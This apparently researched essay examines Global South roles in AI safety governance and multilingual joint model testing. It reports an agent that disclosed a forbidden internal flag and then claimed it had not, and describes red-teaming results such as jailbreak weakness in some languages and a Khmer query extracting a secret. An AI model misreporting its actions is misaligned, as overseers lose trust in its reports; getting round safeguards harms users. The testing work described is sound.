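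Other critics object to how companies build AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of dependence on foreign systems "trained on their own national data". Civil society groups from the Global South wrote in a joint statement, published by the Ugandan policy organisation CIPESA (2026), that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". Okolo and Raji (2026) argue, more mildly, that AI often worsens existing inequalities of power between Western countries and the rest. Testing a finished model would not detect these problems. It can show whether the model will explain how to make a toxin, but not whether the company obtained its data fairly or paid a decent wage to the workers who labelled it.

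Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the safety session at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, described how such gaps persist. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence" and that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages are tested. This can reinforce itself, because researchers measure the risks they have the equipment to measure, and reviewers then find good evidence for those risks. Funders pay for more of the same research, while harms that nobody measured look like anecdotes.

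The choice of risks also affects when companies commit to act. Leading developers publish frameworks describing what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. *Whose Safety?* argues that racial harms are "architecturally absent" from this logic. If a framework has no threshold for a harm, neither test results nor complaints can trigger a commitment to act on it.

Critics make the same argument for other regions. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives*, which covers Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America and Southeast Asia, warns that narrow approaches to AI safety could "entrench global inequities". Even this criticism reached its audience partly through Western organisations. Brookings (2025) hosted a related event in the United States, where the speakers for Southeast Asia and Latin America came from two American organisations,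 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Trust and Safety Foundation respectively.

People may still have this complaint after attending a meeting. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab in Goa, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Two months after that conference, she told the Geneva meeting that the lack of capacity to oversee AI was one of the "least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all.

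### What governments asked for

Governments from the Global South have mostly asked for money, technology and influence. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel in February 2026, over American opposition, Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls for capacity-building, affordable financing, technology transfer and the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". China separately asked the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, and Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

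Two months later, G77's April statement on the Geneva agenda supported the organisers' themes overall but listed subjects that the bloc considered missing or underplayed: financing, jobs, the accountability of technology companies, and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. Many of the minerals come from the Global South. The bloc also asked for travel support and for no simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small and could otherwise miss debates about the agenda.

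The United Nations drew the themes from the General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, so developing countries had already had a say in them. One theme combined safe AI with making national rules compatible. Orembo complains that the safety session therefore discussed how to connect countries' rules rather than what safety means. Her complaint is fair, but the Group of 77 had supported that theme, so Western scientists did not impose it on their own.

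In Geneva the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and the South Centre used almost the same words. The G77 argued in its July statement that the next divide will be over the capacity to shape the technology, so access alone won't be enough. China's ambassador also stressed capacity-building and each country's digital sovereignty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

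None of the bloc's three statements mentions loss of control, weapons or surveillance, although Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A government may well want more computing power but less attention to how its police use it. Letting governments set the questions would therefore add only some of the subjects that scholars say are missing.

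India's position was more mixed. In his foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised its practical approaches, including tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. He also asked for "fair access to compute and data", for responsible openness of models, and for institutions ready to use them. He wrote that the report reviews the concentration of power, though its contents list has no section on that subject. He seemed to be trying to add to the agenda rather than replace it.

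### What happened when India was the host

India had a better chance to set the agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the resulting declaration, which has seven pillars, including access to AI resources, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed it. Vaishnaw told reporters that the goal of spreading AI resources to everyone "has been accepted by all" (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

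The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in the declaration. The closest passage is about "secure and trusted AI" and recommends, among other things, voluntary measures led by industry. The endorsers dropped the extreme risks, and they also didn't mention discrimination, surveillance or failures in local languages, the everyday harms that critics raise.

The New Delhi Declaration's wording was also easy to accept. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding and reports that the United States and China endorsed it. Britain also endorsed it, though neither Britain nor the United States had signed the Paris statement. Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list of endorsers.

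Most of the bargaining happened before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. New proposals that ministers brought to Delhi the following week were probably too late, though governments may have influenced earlier drafts.

The declaration from the 2025 summit in Kigali, Rwanda, had similarly emphasised AI's potential for development more than systemic risk, according to Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. Hosts and guests at both summits talked mostly about AI's benefits and less about harm of any sort.

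### What African governments say at home

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* whether African governments have the same priorities in their own documents. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated how much weight each government gave to development and to safety. Every strategy gave high weight to development, but attention to safety varied a lot. The table shows the nine countries that appear in both sets of documents.

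| Country | Attention to safety in the AI strategy | Attention to safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

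In four of the nine countries, safety got less attention in politicians' public remarks than in the strategies. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, where Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

When these governments do discuss safety, they usually mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural risks, which include the concentration of power and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They think this is a mistake, because countries that join late will have to accept rules and infrastructure that others have already chosen.

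These ratings depend on judgement, and the paper excluded some documents because of language. The ratings may also overstate the gap. According to the same paper, Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as problems for government. Those sound like worries about concentrated power, described in terms more common in Kenya than in the United States.

### The case for a narrow agenda

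Bengio narrowed the International AI Safety Report partly for rigour. About thirty writers would struggle to examine the evidence on AI and biological weapons closely if they had to cover twenty subjects. A superficial chapter on exclusion might briefly satisfy a critic in Nairobi, but it wouldn't help her much.

A small group can also move faster. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out this point before arguing for wider inclusion. Similar countries agree more quickly, and a few countries produce most of the advanced AI that everybody uses, so perhaps only those few need to coordinate. The argument is fairly convincing for instructions on making a pathogen, which a handful of companies could keep out of their models. It is much less convincing for the credit-scoring system, because the lender, the regulator and the rejected trader are all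 in the same country, and none of them belongs to the small group.

Defenders of a narrow scope can also point out that other bodies cover the wider harms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses them alongside loss of control, and found that many of AI's harms fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged people (UN News, 2026).

Extreme risks prompt more action than problems such as faulty medical translation. Safety institutes test models for extreme risks, and companies tie their release decisions to some of those tests. The UN panel can describe a faulty medical translator but can't require anyone to fix it.

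In rich countries this division of labour is quite sensible. Britain has equality law, a data protection regulator and courts that can deal with a biased lender, so its AI Security Institute can concentrate on dangers that nobody else handles. The arrangement fails where those institutions are weak, which was Orembo's point about safeguards. A narrow definition of AI safety written in rich countries may therefore be inadequate for other countries that adopt it.

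### Experts from the Global South who put extreme risks first

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries should pay more attention to the most advanced systems. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

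- Poorer countries often compete through cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing and IT support, foreign companies may bring that work home, and robots may later do the same to factory jobs.
- Better weapons and planning could make armed conflict more destructive in the regions that already have most of it.
- Governments could monitor and suppress opponents more thoroughly, and weak or corrupt courts would be unlikely to stop them.
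- AI systems could manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and many adults have had little schooling.
- Models trained mostly on Western data and Western people's judgements could push other cultures further to the margins.
- Systems whose goals conflict with human values could cause mass death, possibly even human extinction. Abungu and colleagues consider mass deaths in the Global South particularly unjust if the technology mainly benefits richer countries.

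The first five dangers are close to the critics' own concerns, but more powerful systems make them worse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which systems to worry about and how soon. Orembo asks how today's software affects a trader in Mombasa, while Abungu and colleagues focus on what a much better system will do to the whole economy around her. They conclude that "getting serious about AI generally is not enough".

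They also doubt that poorer countries can protect themselves with national laws. People can reach a blocked foreign model through a virtual private network, and the data centre that runs it may be on another continent. They therefore want governments to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western states while the systems are still under development. A narrower agenda might help such a coalition, since its members would have fewer demands to agree on.

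Researchers on both sides of this disagreement have Western ties. Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge with a post at its existential risk centre, Iradukunda was at Harvard, and a Canadian think tank published their paper. Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at an effective altruism conference in London. A sceptic could say that these researchers learned their priorities from Western networks, but they could still hold those priorities sincerely. Canadian and British development programmes funded the work of Segun and colleagues, who criticise the agenda. Abungu also co-wrote the Segun paper, so at least one researcher evidently saw no contradiction between an African agenda about present harms and an urgent concern about future systems.

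The Brookings article that discusses the Kigali summit also tries to combine the two. It argues that shocks from AI will probably fall hardest on states with fewer resources to absorb them, and that lasting innovation requires safety. This may persuade a finance minister who regards safety as a luxury, though she might still want to fix the electricity supply before funding work on loss of control of AI.

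### How to tell a shared agenda from an accepted one

What governments tell their own public about loss of control is better evidence of their concern than what they endorse at international meetings. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all have nominees on the panel that comments on the International AI Safety Report, but Iluobe and Selvan found little about advanced AI's structural risks in what African governments publish. Those three governments seem to have accepted the report's agenda more than they share it. By Iluobe and Selvan's account, Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Because Morocco has no seat on the panel, its concern is harder to explain as politeness to the report's organisers.

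A second sign would be a change that outsiders can trace to a request. In April, the Group of 77 asked for the Geneva Dialogue to cover the environment and for more attention to capacity. The first emerging agreement listed in the co-chairs' summary, in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that countries need "capacity, not access alone". That matches the bloc's argument, although the UN panel had made the same point a few days earlier. The same item lists AI's social, economic, cultural and linguistic implications but omits environmental ones.

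Adding a new subject to the AI safety agenda would mean more if established members gave something up for it. Adding a paragraph on local languages requires almost nothing of them. A company that delayed a release because its model gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili would make a real sacrifice, as would a safety institute that moved staff from cyberattacks to credit scoring. The new subject would also have to survive after its sponsor left. Ireland's work on human rights in the International AI Safety Report only partly survived.

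The most informative evidence may be what newcomers write when they are not given a list of topics. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for red lines that would prohibit mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The report evidently does not present the two agendas as alternatives.

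Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America have formed a network to study AI's effects in local settings, and a co-chair in Geneva mentioned a forthcoming Global South safety report. If its writers are free to choose the contents and still give loss of control a serious chapter, that would be good evidence that they share the concern. If they leave it out, the most likely explanation is that many earlier participants went along with the concern out of politeness.

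## Joint testing and training outside the usual countries

Researchers can influence AI safety without a seat on any panel if they do some of the testing themselves. When a Kenyan engineer marks a chatbot's Swahili answers, she decides what counts as a failure in that language, and a colleague in London who can't read Swahili mostly has to accept her marks. National AI safety institutes have divided up this kind of work in two large multilingual tests. Singapore has also run a smaller test with South Korea and two regional red-teaming challenges, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave so that developers can fix the faults.

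| Exercise | Taking part | Languages | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore challenge, late 2024 | 9 countries | 9 | 4 | 54 experts in person |
| Chatbot test, up to February 2025 | 9 institutes or offices | 10 | 2 | over 6,000 translated prompts |
| Agent test, July 2025 | 9 institutes or offices | 9 | 2 | 156 tasks per language |
| Singapore challenge, January 2026 | 14 countries | 13 | 2 | over 80 experts |
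| Singapore–South Korea test, June 2026 | 2 institutes | not compared | 3 | 12 tasks |

The chatbot and agent tests belong to the international network of institutes founded in 2024. According to the UK government, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the same ten members as at the start, with Kenya still the only one from the Global South. The United States is a member but isn't listed as a participant in either test.

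### How the institutes ran the chatbot test

Singapore led the chatbot test, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and took their questions from three existing collections, one each from the industry consortium MLCommons, Meta and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

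The institutes then translated the prompts into nine languages, mostly by having native speakers correct machine translations. Singapore put the prompts to both models and had a third model grade the answers. Native speakers also recorded whether each answer was acceptable and whether the model had refused. If a speaker and the grading model disagreed, the speaker's judgment counted, but most of the speakers had no part in writing the prompts.

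On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10–15% of it. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to talk them out of their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to those attempts only about half the time. On privacy, however, the best-performing other language scored higher than English, by about 8% on one model and 14% on the other.

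In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. The gap would matter to a clinic in Mombasa choosing between them, but the institutes didn't publish which model was which.

### What native speakers noticed

The comments that native speakers wrote about individual answers are more informative than the averages. Many describe faults that the grading model missed. In one part of the test, Japanese annotators read 800 answers and found 111 unacceptable. The grading model caught 52 of these and passed the other 59, so a company that relied on automatic grading in Japanese would have missed more than half of the failures. Across all the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

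Refusals were also harder to recognise outside English. A model refusing in English tends to begin by saying it cannot help. In Farsi, it often explained first and refused later, or steered the user towards something legal without refusing. The grading model usually missed a refusal unless it came at the start. The Farsi annotator also found answers that were safe by the guidelines but milder than their English equivalents. For example, when a user spoke of denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi one mentioned that girls could benefit from school.

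Translation changed some results. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. In Telugu, the answers were sometimes so garbled that the annotator marked them harmless. Vij and colleagues include the Telugu annotator's suggestion that the safest reply to most of these prompts would have been for the model to admit it didn't understand the language. Over 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English.

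Some of the questions were also odd to ask in these languages. The Telugu prompts included one about whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, because that part of the set came from Japan. One translator put the Japanese into English and another put the English into Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. A team in Hyderabad writing its own questions would probably have asked about other things.

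No team in Hyderabad took part. Canada's institute judged the answers in Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese, Australia's judged Mandarin, and Singapore's judged Malay. Kenya's judged Swahili, the only language in the test assessed by an institution in the Global South. Native speakers abroad worked carefully, but they didn't always apply the rules of the place where people use the language. For example, the Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotator judged the answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* pointless, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

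The test's main results come from one run per language, and Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator. Differences of a few points between languages therefore don't mean much.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The institutes then ran a larger exercise to test AI agents, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Only Singapore's half compared languages. The institutes gave two models the same 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm.

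Some tasks were openly harmful, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were ordinary requests in which the agent came across a malicious instruction while working, or could easily send private information to the wrong person. An agent passed these by avoiding the harm while still helping the user. The stronger model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the weaker one passed 23%.

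The Kenyan results show why it is worth testing separately in Swahili. Of the 93 openly harmful requests, the stronger model refused 31 in Swahili and the weaker one 12. In English, the stronger model refused about half and the weaker one about a third, according to the Japanese team, which also compared its own results with English. The stronger model also agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented. The samples are small and the annotators differed, but the gap between the languages is wide enough to take seriously.

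South Korea's institute compared human ratings of 239 results in English and Korean. Fifty passed in English but failed in Korean, while only nine passed in Korean but failed in English. The Korean annotators noticed that agents more often paused to ask the user a question when working in English, and tended to continue the task without asking when working in Korean. An English-only test would have made these agents look more cautious than they are for Korean users.

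The most worrying finding was that agents often scored better on safety in Farsi than in English when they met a malicious instruction during an ordinary task. Seah and colleagues report the Canadian team's explanation that the agents were less able to follow the instruction or use the tools in Farsi, so they started harmful tasks but failed to finish them. If so, a regulator who read only the scores would mistake the agents' incompetence for safety, and that apparent safety will disappear as models get better at Farsi.

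Automatic grading was an even poorer substitute for human judges in the agent test. The two grading models disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, reaching about two tasks in five in Swahili. These results suggest that automatic grading is least reliable where qualified speakers are scarce, although it is also cheapest there.

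Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them, so its institute helped design the tests as well as evaluate the results. The tasks referred to Safaricom and its mobile money service, M-Pesa. Singapore's team replaced these with their Indian equivalents, Airtel and Airtel Money, in the Hindi version. Ten tasks is a small share of 156, but an institute in a rich country would probably not have based tasks on M-Pesa, and the other countries had to adapt Kenyan examples of fraud to their own circumstances.

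### Singapore's regional challenges

Singapore's two challenges reached more of the Global South than the network did. In November 2024, its digital regulator, IMDA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore from nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how the experts looked for cultural bias in four models, including Claude and Llama. Another 308 people took part online in December.

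The experts helped decide what counted as bias. In workshops before the event, each country's group named its three main concerns, which included caste for India and physical appearance for South Korea. The experts then wrote prompts as ordinary users would and found 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 86.1% of them after a single prompt. Questions about flattering traits worked particularly well. Models that might have avoided naming the poorest city in China named the richest, and also named the South Korean province with the prettiest people.

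Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers and English for the rest. These shares aren't adjusted for how many attempts people made in each language, so they don't show that the models were more than twice as biased in the regional languages. IMDA also notes that the participants' command of the languages influenced the result.

The second challenge, in January 2026, partly fixed this problem by counting attempts. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries received some training and then tried to get simulated apps to reveal protected information. They faced the same seven puzzles in English and in a language of their own country. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines were new to the challenge. The table shows how often attempts succeeded, grouped by the defence that failed.

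| Defence | Success rate in English | Success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request's intent, however worded | 48% | 59% |
| Handling unusual forms of text | 22% | 53% |
| Resisting social or cultural pressure | 38% | 26% |
| Keeping to the app's own instructions | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that the apps were on average more vulnerable in regional languages. The figures clearly support this for two of the four defences. Another was practically a tie, and against social and cultural pressure the apps did better in regional languages. Participants may also have done better in whichever language they used second, because they had already seen the puzzles.

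The local teams' observations are stronger evidence than the averages. The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness and finished the easy puzzles within half an hour. When they tried the same Vietnamese prompts on apps set up in other languages, such as Malay, they got no comparable results. A developer who fixes a weakness in one Southeast Asian language therefore can't assume that the others are safe.

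The Cambodian result was more dramatic. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get secret information out of an app in English. The same app revealed it immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer. The organisers suspect that the model didn't recognise different Khmer expressions as referring to the same secret. This is one person's result with one app, no doubt chosen for the striking contrast, but testing only in English would have missed the fault. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official says that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users change languages.

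The 2026 challenge included five more countries than the 2024 one, but the experts had less say in its subject. In 2024 they defined the biases to look for, while in 2026 the regulator and Terra Systems, a Singaporean technology company, set puzzles with fixed answers. The partner institutes nominated the participants and checked the translations.

This division of labour is more obvious in the guest lists for Singapore's other events. Ten of the 14 countries in the January challenge belong to the Global South. Four months later, when scientists met in Singapore to update the research agenda, India was the only one of those ten with an institution clearly among the contributors. Singapore had working contacts in Hanoi, Phnom Penh and Yangon and had asked people there to find faults, but it apparently didn't consult them about which faults researchers should study next.

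### Two institutes build the same test

South Korea has gone furthest in moving from marking answers to designing research. Its institute judged the Korean answers in the chatbot test, and in the agent test it also ran its own experiments on how model size and settings affected the results. By June 2026 it was an equal partner with Singapore in a new study, whose four Korean authors had all contributed to both earlier tests.

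*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 office and personal tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Nobody tried to trick the agents. Each institute designed six of the tasks, then built its own software to run all 12, with ten runs per task and model.

No model was reliably both correct and safe. Depending on the model and task set, between 16.7% and 58.3% of runs met every requirement on Singapore's system, and between 15% and 35% did on South Korea's. The agents got most steps right, so runs typically failed because of a single mistake. In one case, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer anyway, and then reported that it hadn't.

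This study is valuable because the two institutes got different results, though it doesn't compare languages and so can't show what testing in English had missed. One model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs of Singapore's own tasks on Singapore's system, but in only 35% of runs of the same tasks on South Korea's. The institutes had agreed on the tasks and the marking criteria, yet the results still depended heavily on who built the test. Nobody would have noticed this if Singapore had run everything, as it mostly did in the chatbot test. A second institute that can build its own system is therefore more useful scientifically than one that only supplies translations.

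### Training and the barriers to independent work

The training in these exercises was short. Before the 2026 challenge, participants had a practical session on how AI apps work and where they fail, and practised on a sample app. The competition took three hours, followed by a discussion, and the whole visit lasted three days. That is long enough for a linguist from Vientiane to learn what red teaming is and meet people who do it for a living, but not to start a career. The Singaporean regulator's report doesn't cover what participants did after they went home.

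A few results could last longer. After the first challenge, IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was considering a similar exercise covering more of India's regions and languages. An exercise in which Indian institutions chose the subjects and models would be a better sign of independent expertise than another five places in Singapore. Those institutions already have some people with relevant experience, since the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was India's partner in both challenges.

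Staff numbers are an obvious barrier. The contributor lists for the chatbot and agent tests aren't labelled by country, but each appears to include twelve people from Singapore and four from Kenya. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names five research organisations that supplied Australia's expertise. Four Kenyans who have to translate code, mark hundreds of results and write them up will struggle to develop their own tests as well.

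Computing power is just as uneven, with most of it in the United States and China. Singapore did most of the computing for the chatbot test. In the two network tests, the institutes that also ran models themselves were in Australia, France, Japan and South Korea, and Britain ran the work on cyberattacks. This arrangement let Kenya take part without owning the machines, but it also meant that Kenya depended on another government to get any results.

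Evaluators' access to models limits what they can learn. Neither model in the chatbot test was among the strongest available at the time, and the apps in the 2026 challenge ran on two fairly small open models. A Kenyan evaluator can become very good at finding faults in Gemma without ever being able to examine an unreleased model.

Language is a barrier even in projects meant to look beyond English. Every participant in the 2026 challenge had to be proficient in English as well as a regional language. This requirement is understandable when people from 14 countries share a training session, but it excludes some of the people who best understand how monolingual users talk to a chatbot.

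These countries lose people they have already educated when those people emigrate, as several of the UN panel's African members did. The chatbot test shows the effect in a receiving country, Canada, which had the expertise on Telugu. The test was still good for speakers of the languages it covered, but the experience of designing and running it stayed in the Canadian institute.

People often suspect that longer fellowships speed up emigration by finding talented researchers for employers in Berkeley, London or Oxford. Working abroad doesn't make a researcher's work less independent, and they may do more for Kenya from a well-equipped laboratory abroad than from a badly funded one at home. But if a programme's best graduates all leave, it has not given the country an institution that can disagree with Western ones.

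Local groups are better placed to do that. Staff at Digital Futures Lab in Goa and at Research ICT Africa have publicly criticised the usual agenda, and Masakhane connects researchers on African languages who can write tests without starting from Japanese or American questions. Funding is the main difficulty, because a group in Dakar that the large AI safety charities don't already know may never get the chance to apply.

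On this evidence, the joint tests are building expertise more than recruiting people. Most of those involved work for their own governments or for institutions in their own countries. South Korea's team became a real partner within about a year and a half, but it had resources that Kenya, Cambodia and Laos lack. In those three countries, the tests have so far produced people skilled at judging others' experiments, though Kenya's ten fraud tasks are a promising exception.

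Outsiders can reuse the chatbot test, because Singapore published the prompts in its open-source testing software and anyone can download the two models. The Nairobi researcher with the Swahili chatbot could repeat the test, replace the questions about Yokohama with questions about Kenyan clinics, and publish the result without permission. She couldn't repeat the agent test on the stronger model, because it is closed and the institutes withheld its name.

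## What governments did with the results

The Nairobi researcher can publish her results without anyone's permission, but they won't protect a patient until somebody with authority acts on them. The same is true of a joint statement by famous scientists. Governments now use a lot of the expert bodies' language, particularly about red lines and loss of control, but it is much harder to show that they took it from these bodies or did anything differently as a result.

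### What would count as influence

Suppose Kenya's health ministry ordered hospitals to test chatbots in Swahili, and somebody credited the UN Scientific Panel. The order would have to come after the panel's report. The claim would be stronger if the order repeated the report's wording, especially an unusual phrase, or if a panel member had advised the ministry. There should also be no better explanation, such as a mistranslation that had killed a patient the month before. Timing alone proves very little, because most governments' AI policy is more recent than the first IDAIS meeting.

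The table grades each claim of influence. "Shown" means the people involved acknowledge the link or documents make it clear. "Plausible" means the timing fits, and so does the wording or somebody's role, but other explanations are possible. "Unsupported" means evidence is missing or another explanation fits better. An unsupported claim may still be true, because ministers rarely say which papers they have read.

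| Source | Possible result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red lines, 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Shown |
| IDAIS red lines, 2024 | Risk thresholds in the Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Plausible |
| IDAIS red lines, 2024 | Legal bans in Europe and elsewhere | Unsupported |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | UN human rights chief's call for red lines, 2026 | Plausible |
| IDAIS statements | China's official AI safety frameworks, 2024–2026 | Plausible |
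| Advice from Chinese participants | Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control, 2026 | Plausible |
| IDAIS statements themselves | Xi's remarks and the *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | Unsupported |
| Singapore Consensus | Research funding | Unsupported |
| International AI Safety Report | Other researchers' work | Shown |
| International AI Safety Report | European Union's code for general-purpose AI | Plausible |
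| International AI Safety Report | Decisions by ministries in the Global South | Unsupported |
| Private expert dialogues | Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI, 2026 | Unsupported |

### The red lines after Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five prohibitions, which the Venice participants included in their own proposals six months later.

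The clearest successor is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Campaigners launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. All four IDAIS conveners signed it, as did BAAI, the institute that hosted the Beijing meeting. One of the appeal's organisers, Mark Nitzberg, is executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which helped organise the first dialogue. The campaigners also mention that leading American and Chinese scientists had already asked for specific red lines.

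The appeal attracted a much wider group than IDAIS had. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru, along with over 90 organisations, among them Digital Futures Lab in India and AI Safety Vietnam. The campaign probably gained this breadth partly because it endorses no particular red line, so people who want different treaties can all sign. Its examples include mass surveillance and the safety of children, neither of which was on the Beijing list.

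Governments have done less. Supporters of the appeal collected examples of official rules in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on an OECD website. Most of these rules ban things that people do with AI, whereas IDAIS mainly wanted to ban certain behaviors by AI systems. The European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring and subliminal manipulation, but the European Commission had proposed both bans in 2021, long before the Beijing meeting. Brazil's AI bill, which was not yet law when the post appeared, would ban social scoring and autonomous weapons, but neither was on the Beijing list.

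The closest official match is the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024, in which twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to identify risk thresholds that advanced systems must not cross without effective safeguards. The statement came two months after the Beijing meeting, and some of the same scientists were advising governments at the time. But Anthropic had already published a policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, so the ministers could easily have got the idea from companies. The Seoul wording is also weaker, because a developer could cross a threshold with good enough safeguards, and China did not sign the statement.

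The supporters' post also suggests why governments haven't banned the behaviours on the IDAIS list. A ban needs a definition that can be tested, and some of the behaviours are hard to define that way. It is fairly easy to identify when a system copies itself, but not when it is "seeking power", because an agent that obtains more computing power to finish a user's task may only be doing its job. The supporters think developers of today's language models probably couldn't prove that their systems will stay within such limits. A government that strictly enforced the Venice proposal might therefore have to stop much of the industry, and few ministers would do that based on a statement by a few dozen scientists.

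The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The appeal had been circulating at the UN for a year by then, so it may have influenced him, though human rights officials have wanted limits on surveillance for much longer. Türk can recommend limits but can't impose them. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaigners asked for.

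### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control in increasingly specific terms. The table draws on four sources from 2026: The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*; Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*; and Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. MIRI wants international limits on advanced AI and gathered the encouraging statements, so its selection is not a balanced sample.

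| Date | Source | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China's ambassador to the UN | AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and people must be able to press the stop button |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| September 2025 | Version 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
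| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; users should keep the final decision |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Governments must "forestall loss of control" |
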